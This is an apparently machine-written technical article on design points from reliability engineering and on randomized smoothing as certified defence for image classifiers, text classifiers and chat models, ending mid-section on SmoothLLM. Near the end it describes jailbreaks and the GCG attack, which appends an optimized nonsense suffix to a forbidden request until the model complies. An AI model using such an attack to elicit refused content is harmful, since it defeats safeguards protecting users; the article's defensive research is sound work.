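# Design points and randomized smoothing for language models: token inputs and activation space

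## Design points, Gaussian noise and what they assume

A design point is the most probable way for a system to fail. The term comes from structural reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a bridge, ship or earth slope is to fail when its loads and material strengths are uncertain. Randomized smoothing is a machine learning method that classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and returns the majority answer. When the noise is Gaussian, there is a proof that small changes to the input cannot change that answer. Both methods depend on the distance from a starting point to the nearest failure, measured in standard deviations of the Gaussian noise.

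Large language models fit that geometry badly. Their input is text, which is split into discrete tokens, while their internal computation uses long vectors of real numbers. Gaussian noise has no obvious meaning for tokens, and it is unclear what a Gaussian distribution over the internal vectors would represent. Whether a language model has a most probable failure point, and what we would learn from finding it, depends on which assumptions of the older methods still hold.

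### The nearest failure in standard normal space

A reliability model starts from a performance function g, where g(x) is positive if the structure holds under the uncertain inputs x and zero or negative if it fails. The failure region is the set of inputs with g(x) ≤ 0, and the failure probability P is the chance that a random input falls in that region. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (Agrell and Dahl, 2020) explains that engineering rules usually put an upper limit on P, and that engineers rarely read P as a literal frequency because the model is not the real structure.

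The obvious way to estimate P is to draw N random inputs and take the fraction that fail. The relative error of this estimate is √((1 − P)/(NP)). Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) use this formula in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* to show why the method is so inefficient. If P is one in a thousand, a relative error of 10% requires about 100,000 draws, and each draw may be a long computer simulation.

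Design-point methods avoid most of this work through a change of coordinates. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an uncertain quantity X has cumulative distribution function F, then Φ⁻¹(F(X)) is standard normal. Engineers apply this to one variable at a time, conditioning on the variables already transformed, and so turn a whole set of dependent inputs into independent standard normal ones. (For inputs that are Gaussian to begin with, a linear change of coordinates is enough, and its name is whitening.) In the new space the density is

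φ(u) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖u‖²/2),

where n is the number of inputs. It depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows, so the failing point with the highest density is also the nearest one:

u* = the point with the smallest ‖u‖ among those with g(u) ≤ 0.

The design point u* is the point on the failure surface closest to the origin, and its distance from the origin, β = ‖u*‖, is the reliability index. The engineers Hasofer and Lind proposed this index, which *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) describes as the shortest distance to the failure surface, measured in standard deviations.

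To get from β to a probability, engineers replace the boundary of the failure region with its tangent plane at u*. A standard normal vector has the same one-dimensional distribution along every direction, so the chance of falling beyond a plane at distance β is Φ(−β), whatever the number of dimensions. Hence the first-order estimate:

P ≈ Φ(−β).

An index of 2 corresponds to a failure probability of 2.3%, an index of 3 to 0.13% and an index of 4 to 0.003%. The estimate is exact for a flat boundary. For a convex failure region it is an upper bound, because the whole region lies beyond the tangent plane. If the boundary curves around the origin, the true probability can be much higher. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) gives the usual condition for using the estimate, that the failure surface is differentiable and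 almost linear in standard normal space.

In an example from soil mechanics, *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (Robjanghvad and Youwai, 2026) models a three-metre earth slope whose strength varies randomly from place to place, with 200 standard normal numbers describing each possible slope. Of 1,000 simulated slopes, 113 failed. A linear model fitted to 500 of the simulations has its design point at β = 1.23, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−1.23) = 0.109, compared with 0.113 from the count. The design point is itself a slope, whose cohesion (the part of soil strength that does not depend on pressure) is 86% of the mean overall but only 72% in a patch below the face, while the friction angle hardly changes. A full simulation of this slope gave a safety factor of 0.994, where anything below 1 is a failure. The design point therefore shows an engineer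 where the slope is weak as well as how likely it is to fail. For a language model, knowing the weakness might well be more useful than knowing the probability.

In high dimensions, typical failures lie far from the "most probable failure point". Gaussian samples almost never fall near the origin, where the density peaks. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains that they lie in a thin shell about √n from the origin, because there is so much more volume at that distance. With 200 dimensions √n is about 14.1, so the random slopes, including the failing ones, lie roughly 14 from the origin. None of the 113 failures is likely to resemble a design point at distance 1.23. If the boundary is flat, the failing slopes all have a displacement of at least 1.23 along one particular direction. The design point has a displacement of 1.23 along that direction and zero in the other 199.

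### Sampling around the design point

Engineers also use the design point to decide where to sample. Importance sampling draws inputs from a density q under which failures are common, and multiplies each failure by the ratio of the original density f to q:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The weights keep the estimate unbiased for any q that covers the failure region. The ideal q is the original density restricted to that region and rescaled. It would give an estimate with zero variance, but writing it down requires knowing P. A common substitute is a standard normal density centred on the design point, q(u) = φ(u − u*), with weights exp(−u*·u + ‖u*‖²/2). This shift is a special case of exponential tilting, which multiplies a distribution by the exponential of a score and renormalizes.

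When Robjanghvad and Youwai made the soil somewhat stronger, only 1 of 1,000 ordinary samples failed, which left a 95% interval for P from 0.00018 to 0.0056. They therefore moved the centre of sampling to a point 3.03 from the origin, and 128 of 300 samples failed. This point was an approximate design point, derived from a method of slope analysis that needs less computation. A failing sample at that centre counts as about one hundredth of a failure. The weighted estimate was 0.00091, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. The first-order estimate was about a quarter lower, at 0.00067, even though its linear model used the new failing samples. A linear model of the ordinary samples alone had given 0.0016, which shows that extrapolating from such samples into the tail is risky even in a problem this close to linear.

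Almost none of those 300 samples can have been close to the centre, for the same reason that ordinary samples are not close to the origin. The method works because the shift acts along the one direction that matters and leaves the rest of the noise unchanged. Because the samples lie far from the centre, the spread of the sampling density also has to be chosen carefully. *Important sampling in high dimensions* reports that design-point densities still work with many Gaussian variables only if their covariance meets a condition, and the slope study met it by keeping the covariance at the identity.

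Finding the right point is harder. Kinnear and DiazDelaO discuss a two-variable test problem in which the system fails if x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5, so the design point is (4, 0). The safety margin drops steeply at first along the x₂ axis and then levels off, while along the x₁ axis it barely changes until 3.5 and then drops sharply. Sampling methods that move towards failure from the most promising samples so far often follow the x₂ axis and never reach the design point. A run that covers only that part of the failure region returns roughly Φ(−5) instead of Φ(−4), which is too small by a factor of about 110, and nothing in its output reveals the error. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, list several competing design points, as in this example, along with high dimension and strongly nonlinear boundaries,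 as the conditions under which first- and second-order estimates go wrong. A language model plausibly meets all three conditions.

### The same geometry in image classifiers

An image is a list of pixel values, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per value. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's error rate under random noise largely explains why these errors lie so close to images it classifies correctly, which had puzzled researchers for several years.

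Take a correctly classified image x₀, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the first-order estimate runs backwards and gives the distance from the image to the nearest error:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here d/σ is the reliability index, with the clean image as the origin. For μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so the distance d is 0.233. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which is 5.54 for a small CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 38.8 for a 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values). So a classifier that classifies the larger image correctly under 99% of random disturbances of length 38.8 still has an error at distance 0.233, about 167 times closer. This is possible because random noise is spread over all directions, and very little of it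 points towards the boundary.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies fail, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. The search gives only an upper limit on the true distance because it can miss a nearer error, and individual images can be far from the prediction. For one picture of a panda, the formula put the nearest image classified as "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246. A search aimed at that class found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

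The error rate alone cannot establish that the boundary is flat. Suppose a classifier failed on everything outside a ball of radius 38.96 around the 150,528-value image, and on nothing inside it. Noise with σ = 0.1 would still cause errors about 1% of the time, yet the nearest error would be 38.96 away instead of the 0.233 that a flat boundary would give. Ford and colleagues use a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives a result for failure regions of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the *noisy* copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The ball example is consistent with this, since a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from the ball's surface. But the theorem doesn't cover the clean image, which corresponds to the origin in reliability analysis. Inferring that image's distance to the nearest error from the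 error rate does require a flat boundary.

### A guarantee from Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing gets around the unknown shape of the boundary by changing the classifier. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns, for an input x, the class that f most often assigns to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of g stays the same for every change to x shorter than

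R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value across its whole range of 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart. Suppose there are only two classes, an attacker shifts the input by δ, and we know only that f returns class A with probability at least p_A when the noise is centred on x. The worst case is the classifier that meets this condition but is least likely to return A when the noise is centred on x + δ. By the lemma, this classifier returns A where the ratio of the old noise density to the new one exceeds a threshold. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio depends only on position along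 δ, so the A region ends at a flat plane perpendicular to δ. After the shift, this classifier returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and every other classifier that meets the condition returns A with at least that probability. This bound stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two classes and μ = 1 − p_A, the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the flat-boundary distance again. As an estimate for the base classifier f, this distance could be too high or too low, but as a bound for the smoothed classifier g it needs no assumption about f. The bound is also tight, because for any shift longer than R, some base classifier matches the observed probabilities and yet changes its smoothed answer. The bound covers only g. The base classifier may have errors well inside the certified radius, so someone who deploys f without the noise and the vote gets no guarantee.

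Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues used a lower confidence limit estimated from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet, their classifiers were right with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of test images, and with a radius of at least 3 on 12%. Certifying a large radius raises the rare-event problem from reliability analysis. A radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence needs on the order of 100,000 samples, even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, because it takes that many to rule out a small remaining error rate.

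### How a language model processes text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. The model then looks up each token in a table that has one vector for each vocabulary entry, usually thousands of numbers long. This vector is the token's embedding, and the lookup turns discrete text into continuous quantities.

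The sequence of embeddings then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a new vector for each token position from the current vectors at that position and earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry. The formula exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) turns the logit zᵢ into the probability that token i comes next. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

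One can therefore define a failure region over prompts, over sequences of embeddings, or over the activations at a chosen layer. For example, if the unwanted behaviour is giving instructions that the model was trained to refuse, the failure region over prompts is the set of all jailbreaks, the prompts that elicit those instructions. Models usually sample each token at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The definition needs a rule for which prompts count, such as a threshold on the probability of the unwanted reply. If prompt length is limited, the set is finite, but there are still far too many prompts to check each one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens.

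### What the Gaussian methods take for granted

All of these methods need a meaningful measure of distance. In pixel space, a change of length 0.233 is small wherever it occurs, but prompts have no agreed scale like this. Replacing "start" with "begin" leaves a request's meaning unchanged and replacing "safe" with "unsafe" may reverse it, though each changes only one word. Embeddings and activations have Euclidean distances, but equal distances need not correspond to equal changes in meaning or behaviour, and which failing point is nearest depends on the choice of coordinates.

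For the earth slope, the Gaussian describes real uncertainty about the soil, so β can be converted into a failure probability. In smoothing for image classifiers, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on every pixel is used to measure distance and does not describe the photographs that the classifier receives. The resulting distance therefore does not show how often the classifier will fail in use. Prompts arrive with different frequencies, but these are probabilities of individual prompts, not a continuous probability density. This is less of a problem for smoothing than for the design point. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines the method for noise of any distribution, so the noise could be random word changes, provided someone works out what kind of radius such noise certifies.

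Gaussian noise also produces points in every direction, and the methods treat all of them as possible inputs. This is nearly true of images, because a noisy photograph becomes another photograph after rounding. But a point halfway between the embeddings of two tokens generally belongs to no token, so nobody can cause a failure there by typing text. It is harder still to tell whether an activation vector is reachable, meaning that some actual prompt produces it.

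The first-order estimate also assumes a smooth boundary, as do the usual searches for u*, which follow the gradient of g. A language model's logits vary continuously with its embeddings, so gradients are available there, though the panda example is a reason to be cautious about flat approximations built on them. Tokens are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow from one to another. The argument of Cohen and colleagues doesn't require the base classifier to be smooth, which makes randomized smoothing easier to carry over to text than the design-point method.

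## Smoothing a text classifier by random word changes

For text, random edits can replace Gaussian noise, and the smoothed classifier again returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier f answers A on a randomly edited copy of a text x. An attacker who changes a few words produces a new text x′, with its own randomly edited copies and its own probability p_A(x′). To certify the answer, we need a limit on how far p_A(x′) can fall below p_A.

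That limit depends on how much the two sets of copies have in common. For every edited text z that could come out, take the smaller of its two probabilities, starting from x and starting from x′, and add these up over all z. Call the sum the overlap, ω. The classifier gives the same answer to z wherever z came from, so only the part outside the overlap can hurt:

p_A(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − ω).

A therefore keeps its majority under the attack if p_A − (1 − ω) exceeds 1/2. A also remains the top class if its lead over the runner-up, p_A − p_B, exceeds 2(1 − ω), since the attack can lower p_A by at most 1 − ω and raise p_B by at most the same amount.

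The Gaussian proof was harder because the ratio of the two noise densities varies continuously along the attacker's shift. With the simplest random edits, an edited text is either equally likely from both starting texts or possible from only one, so the worst case can be found by counting. Stronger noise increases the overlap but destroys more of the text. Deleting every word would give complete overlap (ω = 1), but the classifier's output would no longer depend on its input.

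### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied this idea to attackers who replace words with synonyms. The attacker takes synonyms from a fixed table, which pairs two words if their vectors in GloVe, a published set of word vectors, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The defender has a second, usually larger list for each word, called the perturbation set. To make a random copy, the defender replaces every word independently with a word drawn uniformly from its perturbation set. The copies need not be good English. One of the paper's illustrations turns "An old story for young girls" into "An aged tale for boyish ladies".

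Suppose the attacker replaces one word with a synonym, and the perturbation sets of the two words have the same size and share a fraction q of their members. Then the overlap is q. Because the defender draws each word independently, the fractions multiply when the attacker changes several words. For an attacker who can change R words, Ye and colleagues take the worst synonym for each word and then the R words with the smallest fractions:

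ω = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

If three changed words each leave 90% of the perturbation set in common, ω is 0.729, and the lead must exceed 0.542. Ye and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about f than its probabilities on copies of x.

In the experiments, the attacker could replace every word in the text. In a 231-word film review, a shared fraction of 0.99 for each word would reduce the overlap to about 0.1, but the certificate works because the fraction is exactly 1 for many words. The defender builds each word's perturbation set by following chains of synonyms, keeping only the K nearest words if the chain contains more than K. Otherwise, every word in the chain has the same perturbation set, so the random copies have the same distribution whichever synonym the attacker chose.

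K therefore controls how much the noise hides. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, K = 20 gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews but only 65.6% certified accuracy, the share of reviews the classifier gets right with a certificate. At K = 100, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. At K = 1,000, they were 67.5% and 65.1%. Nearly every correct answer then came with a certificate, but the noise had made many more answers wrong.

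Earlier certified defences computed the range of possible values at each layer of the network, which is hard to do for large models. Smoothing requires only the model's outputs, so Ye and colleagues could apply it to the language model BERT. They certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. Ordinary BERT scored 91% on the same task, but a synonym attack cut that to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of only 24.9%, though the best earlier method reached 14.0%.

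### Hiding random words

This guarantee does not cover an attacker who uses a word outside the table. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the table. Their method, RanMASK, replaces most of the words with a blank symbol and classifies what remains. BERT-type models suit this well because they are first trained to guess hidden words.

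Take a text of N words. For each copy, the defender chooses k positions uniformly at random, keeps the words there and hides the rest. The attacker replaces the words at R positions with anything at all. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the kept positions, where C(N, k) is the number of k-element subsets of N things, and C(N − R, k) of those choices avoid all R changed positions. The chance that no changed word is visible is therefore

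P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

In those copies the original and the altered text look identical, blanks included, so f must give the same answer to both. Now split p_A into two parts, according to whether a changed position is visible:

p_A = P(f answers A, none visible) + P(f answers A, at least one visible).

The first part is the same for the altered text. The second part is at most 1 − P₀, and in the worst case the attacker destroys all of it. Hence

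p_A(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − P₀),

and the majority holds if the right-hand side is above 1/2. This is the general bound with ω = P₀.

Consider a news item of 40 words, with four words kept and five changed. Then

P₀ = (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.573.

At least one changed word is visible in 42.7% of the copies, so p_A must exceed 0.927. With six changed words, P₀ is 0.507 and p_A must exceed 0.993. With seven, P₀ is 0.448, and no certificate is possible even if f gives the right answer on every copy. The largest radius that can be certified therefore depends only on the length of the text and the masking rate. For a single changed word, P₀ is 1 − k/N, so the defender must hide more than half of the text to certify anything.

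The base classifier still has to work from only the unmasked words, four out of 40 in this example, so Zeng and colleagues trained it on masked texts. As in the Gaussian case, they replaced p_A with a lower confidence limit computed from a sample of masked copies.

### An average in place of the worst case

The bound of 1 − P₀ assumes that f answers A on every copy in which a changed position is visible. Zeng and colleagues tightened it by writing β for the actual share of A answers among those copies of the original text. The second part of p_A is then exactly β(1 − P₀), and the condition becomes

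p_A − β(1 − P₀) > 1/2.

This is correct if β is the value for the positions that the attacker chooses. The defender doesn't know those positions, so Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over random ones. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, they sampled 200 sets of changed positions for each text, and 10,000 sets of kept positions for each of those. The averages were almost identical to p_A at every masking rate, so Zeng and colleagues set β equal to p_A, which simplifies the condition to p_A × P₀ > 1/2. In the 40-word example, p_A then has to exceed 0.873 instead of 0.927.

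The agreement between β and p_A would have appeared for any classifier. If the changed positions are random, every set of k kept positions has the same chance of including one of them. Knowing that a changed position is visible therefore gives no information about which words the classifier sees, and the average of β is exactly p_A. The agreement need not hold for an attacker, who does not choose positions at random.

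Suppose p_A is 0.9, an attacker changes five of 40 words, and each copy keeps four words. The simplified test passes, because 0.9 × 0.573 is 0.516, which is above 0.5. But if those five words carry most of the evidence, f may be right on every copy that keeps at least one of them. Then β is 1, and replacing the five words can push p_A(x′) down to 0.473. Real text often has a few decisive words, particularly in statements of opinion. The version with β = 1 is a proof, while the tightened version is a good approximation for changes at typical positions but can fail for the changes an attacker would prefer.

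### What RanMASK certified

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on AG News and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the base classifier. They drew 1,000 test texts from each dataset and used 1,000 masked copies of each text to choose the answer and 5,000 to certify it, at 95% confidence. They reported certifying over half of the AG News texts against changes to any five words, and over half of the SST-2 sentences against changes to any two. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeat both figures in the journal version.

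Both numbers are probably one too high. At a masking rate of 40%, a changed word is visible in about 60% of the copies, so p_A × P₀ can't exceed about 0.4 and no text can pass the test for even one changed word. Yet the AG News results list a median of one word at that rate. The published algorithm explains this, because it raises its count of words until a check fails and then returns the count that failed. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a different group, reports a rerun of RanMASK on AG News with medians of 2, 4 and 4 words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, compared with 3, 5 and 5 in the original paper.

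The effect of masking on accuracy is clearer. On AG News, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, it fell from 92.4% with 20% masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and at 90% the classifier did no better than guessing. A handful of random words is often enough to identify the topic of a news item, but the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one adjective, which heavy masking usually hides.

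RanMASK also did better than ordinary RoBERTa against actual attacks. TextFooler, a program that swaps important words for synonyms, left RoBERTa with 15.8% accuracy on AG News and RanMASK with 55.1%. Such results depend on what the attacker can see, though. TextFooler looks for small changes in the model's scores, and a majority vote over many copies often doesn't change until it flips. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy against TextFooler when it returned votes, but only 26.1% when it returned averaged scores. Much of the apparent robustness came from the attack program having no score changes to guide it. A certificate avoids this weakness in the test.

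### Insertions, deletions and reordering

SAFER and RanMASK compare texts position by position. If an attacker inserts one word at the start, every later word shifts by one place, so nearly every position changes. A certificate against five substitutions does not cover that one insertion.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, handled the problem by treating a text as a list of embeddings plus an ordering, with separate noise for each kind of attack:

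- For synonym substitution, the random replacement favours close synonyms over distant ones. In a 50-word sentence, a radius of 200 allows the attacker to swap each word for any of its four closest synonyms.
- For reordering, the defender shuffles words within groups. The radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where λ sets the extent of the shuffling, and it limits the total number of places by which words move.
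- For insertion, the defender shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, which gives the usual Gaussian radius in embedding space.
- For deletion, the defender shuffles the text and blanks each word with a fixed probability.

The tests covered AG News, Amazon reviews and IMDB, and certification used 100,000 randomly changed copies of each text. With BERT on IMDB, the best certified accuracies were 89.6% for substitution, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 91.5% for a standard BERT. These certified accuracies are not tied to a minimum radius, so they do not show how large an attack the classifier withstands.

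The radii cover less than the names of the operations suggest. For BERT, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an insertion radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours in embedding space, but only about 11% from its 50 nearest, so an unrelated word is likely to fall outside it. Deletions can exceed the reordering radius. Removing the first word of a 40-word text moves the other 39 words forward by one place each and the empty slot back by 39, a total of 78, but the reordering radius can't exceed 40, even for a classifier that gives the same answer on every copy. Huang and colleagues proved in *CERT-ED* that for texts longer than two words, these certificates do not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary deletion or insertion.

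Their own, simpler method deletes each word independently with probability p_del, closes the gaps and classifies the shortened text. Its certificate uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

The argument for substitutions resembles the one for masking. If the attacker replaces r words, the chance that all r positions are deleted is p_del^r, and the shortened copies of the two texts then have the same distribution. The overlap is therefore at least p_del^r, and A keeps its lead if

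p_A − p_B > 2(1 − p_del^r).

Insertions and deletions need more care because the two texts differ in length. Huang and colleagues showed that, for a given number of edits, the bound is weakest when all of them are substitutions, so the same condition covers any mixture. Solving for r gives the certified radius, rounded down to a whole number:

r = log((2 + p_B − p_A)/2) / log(p_del).

With p_del = 0.9 and a unanimous vote, r is 6.58 before rounding, so no one can certify more than six edits at this deletion rate. Masking 90% of a long text has nearly the same limit, because P₀ is then close to 0.9^R. Deletion has the advantage that its six edits can be of any kind.

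Huang and colleagues compared deletion and masking on five datasets, again with RoBERTa. At a rate of 90%, both methods had a median radius of 6, the maximum possible at that rate, on SpamAssassin (emails, averaging 228 words) and LUN (reliable and unreliable news, averaging 270 words). On IMDB, where reviews are of similar length, both had a median of 2. On satirical and genuine news averaging 385 words, at a rate of 95%, the median was 8 edits for deletion and 7 substitutions for masking, and deletion was also more accurate (92.1% against 90.1%). Masking did better than deletion on short AG News items, perhaps because the blanks preserve the text's length and the spacing of its words.

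Raising the rate to 99% increased the median radius to 25 edits on SpamAssassin and 19 on LUN. At that rate, each copy contains two or three words on average. Accuracy dropped from about 98% at a rate of 90% to 84.2% on SpamAssassin and 86.9% on LUN. On IMDB it dropped to 68.0%.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed rate treats short and long texts alike. Deleting 90% of a 30-word review leaves three words, while a 1,000-word review keeps 100, far more than the classifier may need. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate grow with length. A text of n words has the deletion rate

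max(p_min, 1 − m/n),

so the expected number of remaining words is about m once a text is long enough. For IMDB with p_min = 0.9, m is 23, and the rate for a 1,000-word review is 97.7%. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts training texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of remaining words in each group.

The proof becomes harder because the attacker can now influence the noise. Inserting words makes the text longer, which raises the deletion rate for every word, so the same shortened copy has different probabilities under the original and altered texts. To bound the loss, the AdaptDel proof uses the least favourable classifier consistent with the measured p_A, which is the one that answers A on the copies that become rarest after the attack. The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and on how many words they share in the same order. An algorithm can therefore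 check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions without generating any altered texts. It starts with one edit, adds one at a time, and stops when some combination could overturn the vote.

The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and the mean certified radius in edits. Incorrect answers count as a radius of zero.

| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | CERT-ED, 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
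|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five star ratings (134) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN (270) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius for spam and unreliable news, but lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points. It adds little on sentiment, and the average certificate on Yelp still covers less than one edit. The paper also measures the number of texts inside each certified region. On SpamAssassin, the median count rose from about 10³⁹ to 10⁷³. This gain is smaller than it sounds, because each additional edit multiplies the count by a million or more.

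Deletion also saves time, because shorter copies are faster to classify. On a data-centre GPU, choosing and certifying an answer for one IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. Each method used 5,000 copies of the review, whereas an unsmoothed classifier classifies the review once.

### Word counts and meaning

A certified radius in words is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest text that changes the vote. In that respect it resembles the reliability index, but it has no corresponding design point. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, about 2 × 10²⁹ texts differ from a given 40-word text in exactly five words, and all of them are equally far from it. If several of them change the vote, they cannot be ranked by distance.

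The noise probabilities also don't establish how likely someone is to write a given failing text. SAFER draws uniformly from its perturbation sets, so every failing text it can produce is equally probable. RanMASK and CERT-ED produce texts full of blanks or gaps, and the probability of such a fragment is not the probability that someone would write the attacked text. The staircase-shaped noise in Text-CRS ranks synonyms by closeness, but the ranking comes from the defender's choice of word vectors.

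The main objection to counting edits is that the count does not measure change in meaning. Inserting "not" before the only adjective in a review is one edit, and it can reverse the correct label. If the smoothed classifier is certified for one edit, it must then give the new review the old label, which is now wrong. A paraphrase can also keep the meaning while changing most of the words, which puts it outside every radius in this section. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *CERT-ED* that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, such as sentiment analysis, and *AdaptDel* describes edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

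Synonym sets are one response, since they allow only changes that should not affect the label. Zeng and colleagues object that this restricts the attacker unrealistically. Attack programs may draw on up to 50 synonyms for a word, use a language model to find replacements that suit the sentence, or write "football" as "fo0tba1l". None of these replacements has to be in the defender's synonym table. Ye and colleagues left attacks with words outside the table to future work. The objection seems decisive for a spam filter, because spammers choose their own words. In that setting, a guarantee that covers some irrelevant texts is better than one the sender can avoid with a misspelling.

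For sentiment, the objection to word counts remains strong. A better synonym table would not fully answer it, because it is hard to say which attacks preserve meaning. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare original texts with altered versions that had fooled a classifier and passed an automatic check for similar meaning. ChatGPT judged that 73% of the altered versions kept the original meaning, but only 53% of the reordered Amazon reviews did. ChatGPT was not a fully reliable judge in 2023, but if it was roughly right, many of the attacks that researchers counted as successful had changed the text's meaning.

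The defender's noise can damage meaning too. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports smoothed accuracy for a classifier that reads text and images together. Accuracy was 75.7% when random words replaced a tenth of the prompt's text, 32.4% when they replaced a quarter and 3.8% when they replaced half. RanMASK kept 91% accuracy on AG News with nine tenths of the words hidden. The tasks differ, but a blank does not mislead the classifier as a random word can, and Zeng and colleagues had trained the RanMASK classifier on masked text. *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and fills the gaps with similar ones. This keeps the copies closer to the original meaning, but the defender again has to decide which words are similar.

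## Smoothing the prompts of chat models

Smoothing counts a classifier's labels across edited copies of a text. A chat model returns free text instead of a label, and even two refusals rarely use exactly the same words, so few replies would match if they were counted directly. Smoothing a chat model therefore requires a judge, usually another language model or a list of typical refusal phrases, to assign each reply a label such as "safe" or "harmful".

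Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, describe three quantities that a defender could smooth. The first is the score of a detector that estimates from the prompt alone whether it is harmful. The second is the chance that the reply does not begin with "sure", the opening that many attack programs try to force. The third and most general is the judge's verdict on the complete reply. This requires the most computation because the model has to generate a full reply, one token at a time, for every copy. With the 5,000 copies per text that RanMASK used, a chat model would generate 5,000 replies to answer one question.

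### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, needed only 20 copies or fewer. They mainly defended against GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that appends a string of characters to a forbidden request and keeps altering the string until the model complies. The resulting suffix usually looks like nonsense. When Robey and colleagues changed a small percentage of its characters at random, the attack's success rate often dropped by more than a factor of ten.

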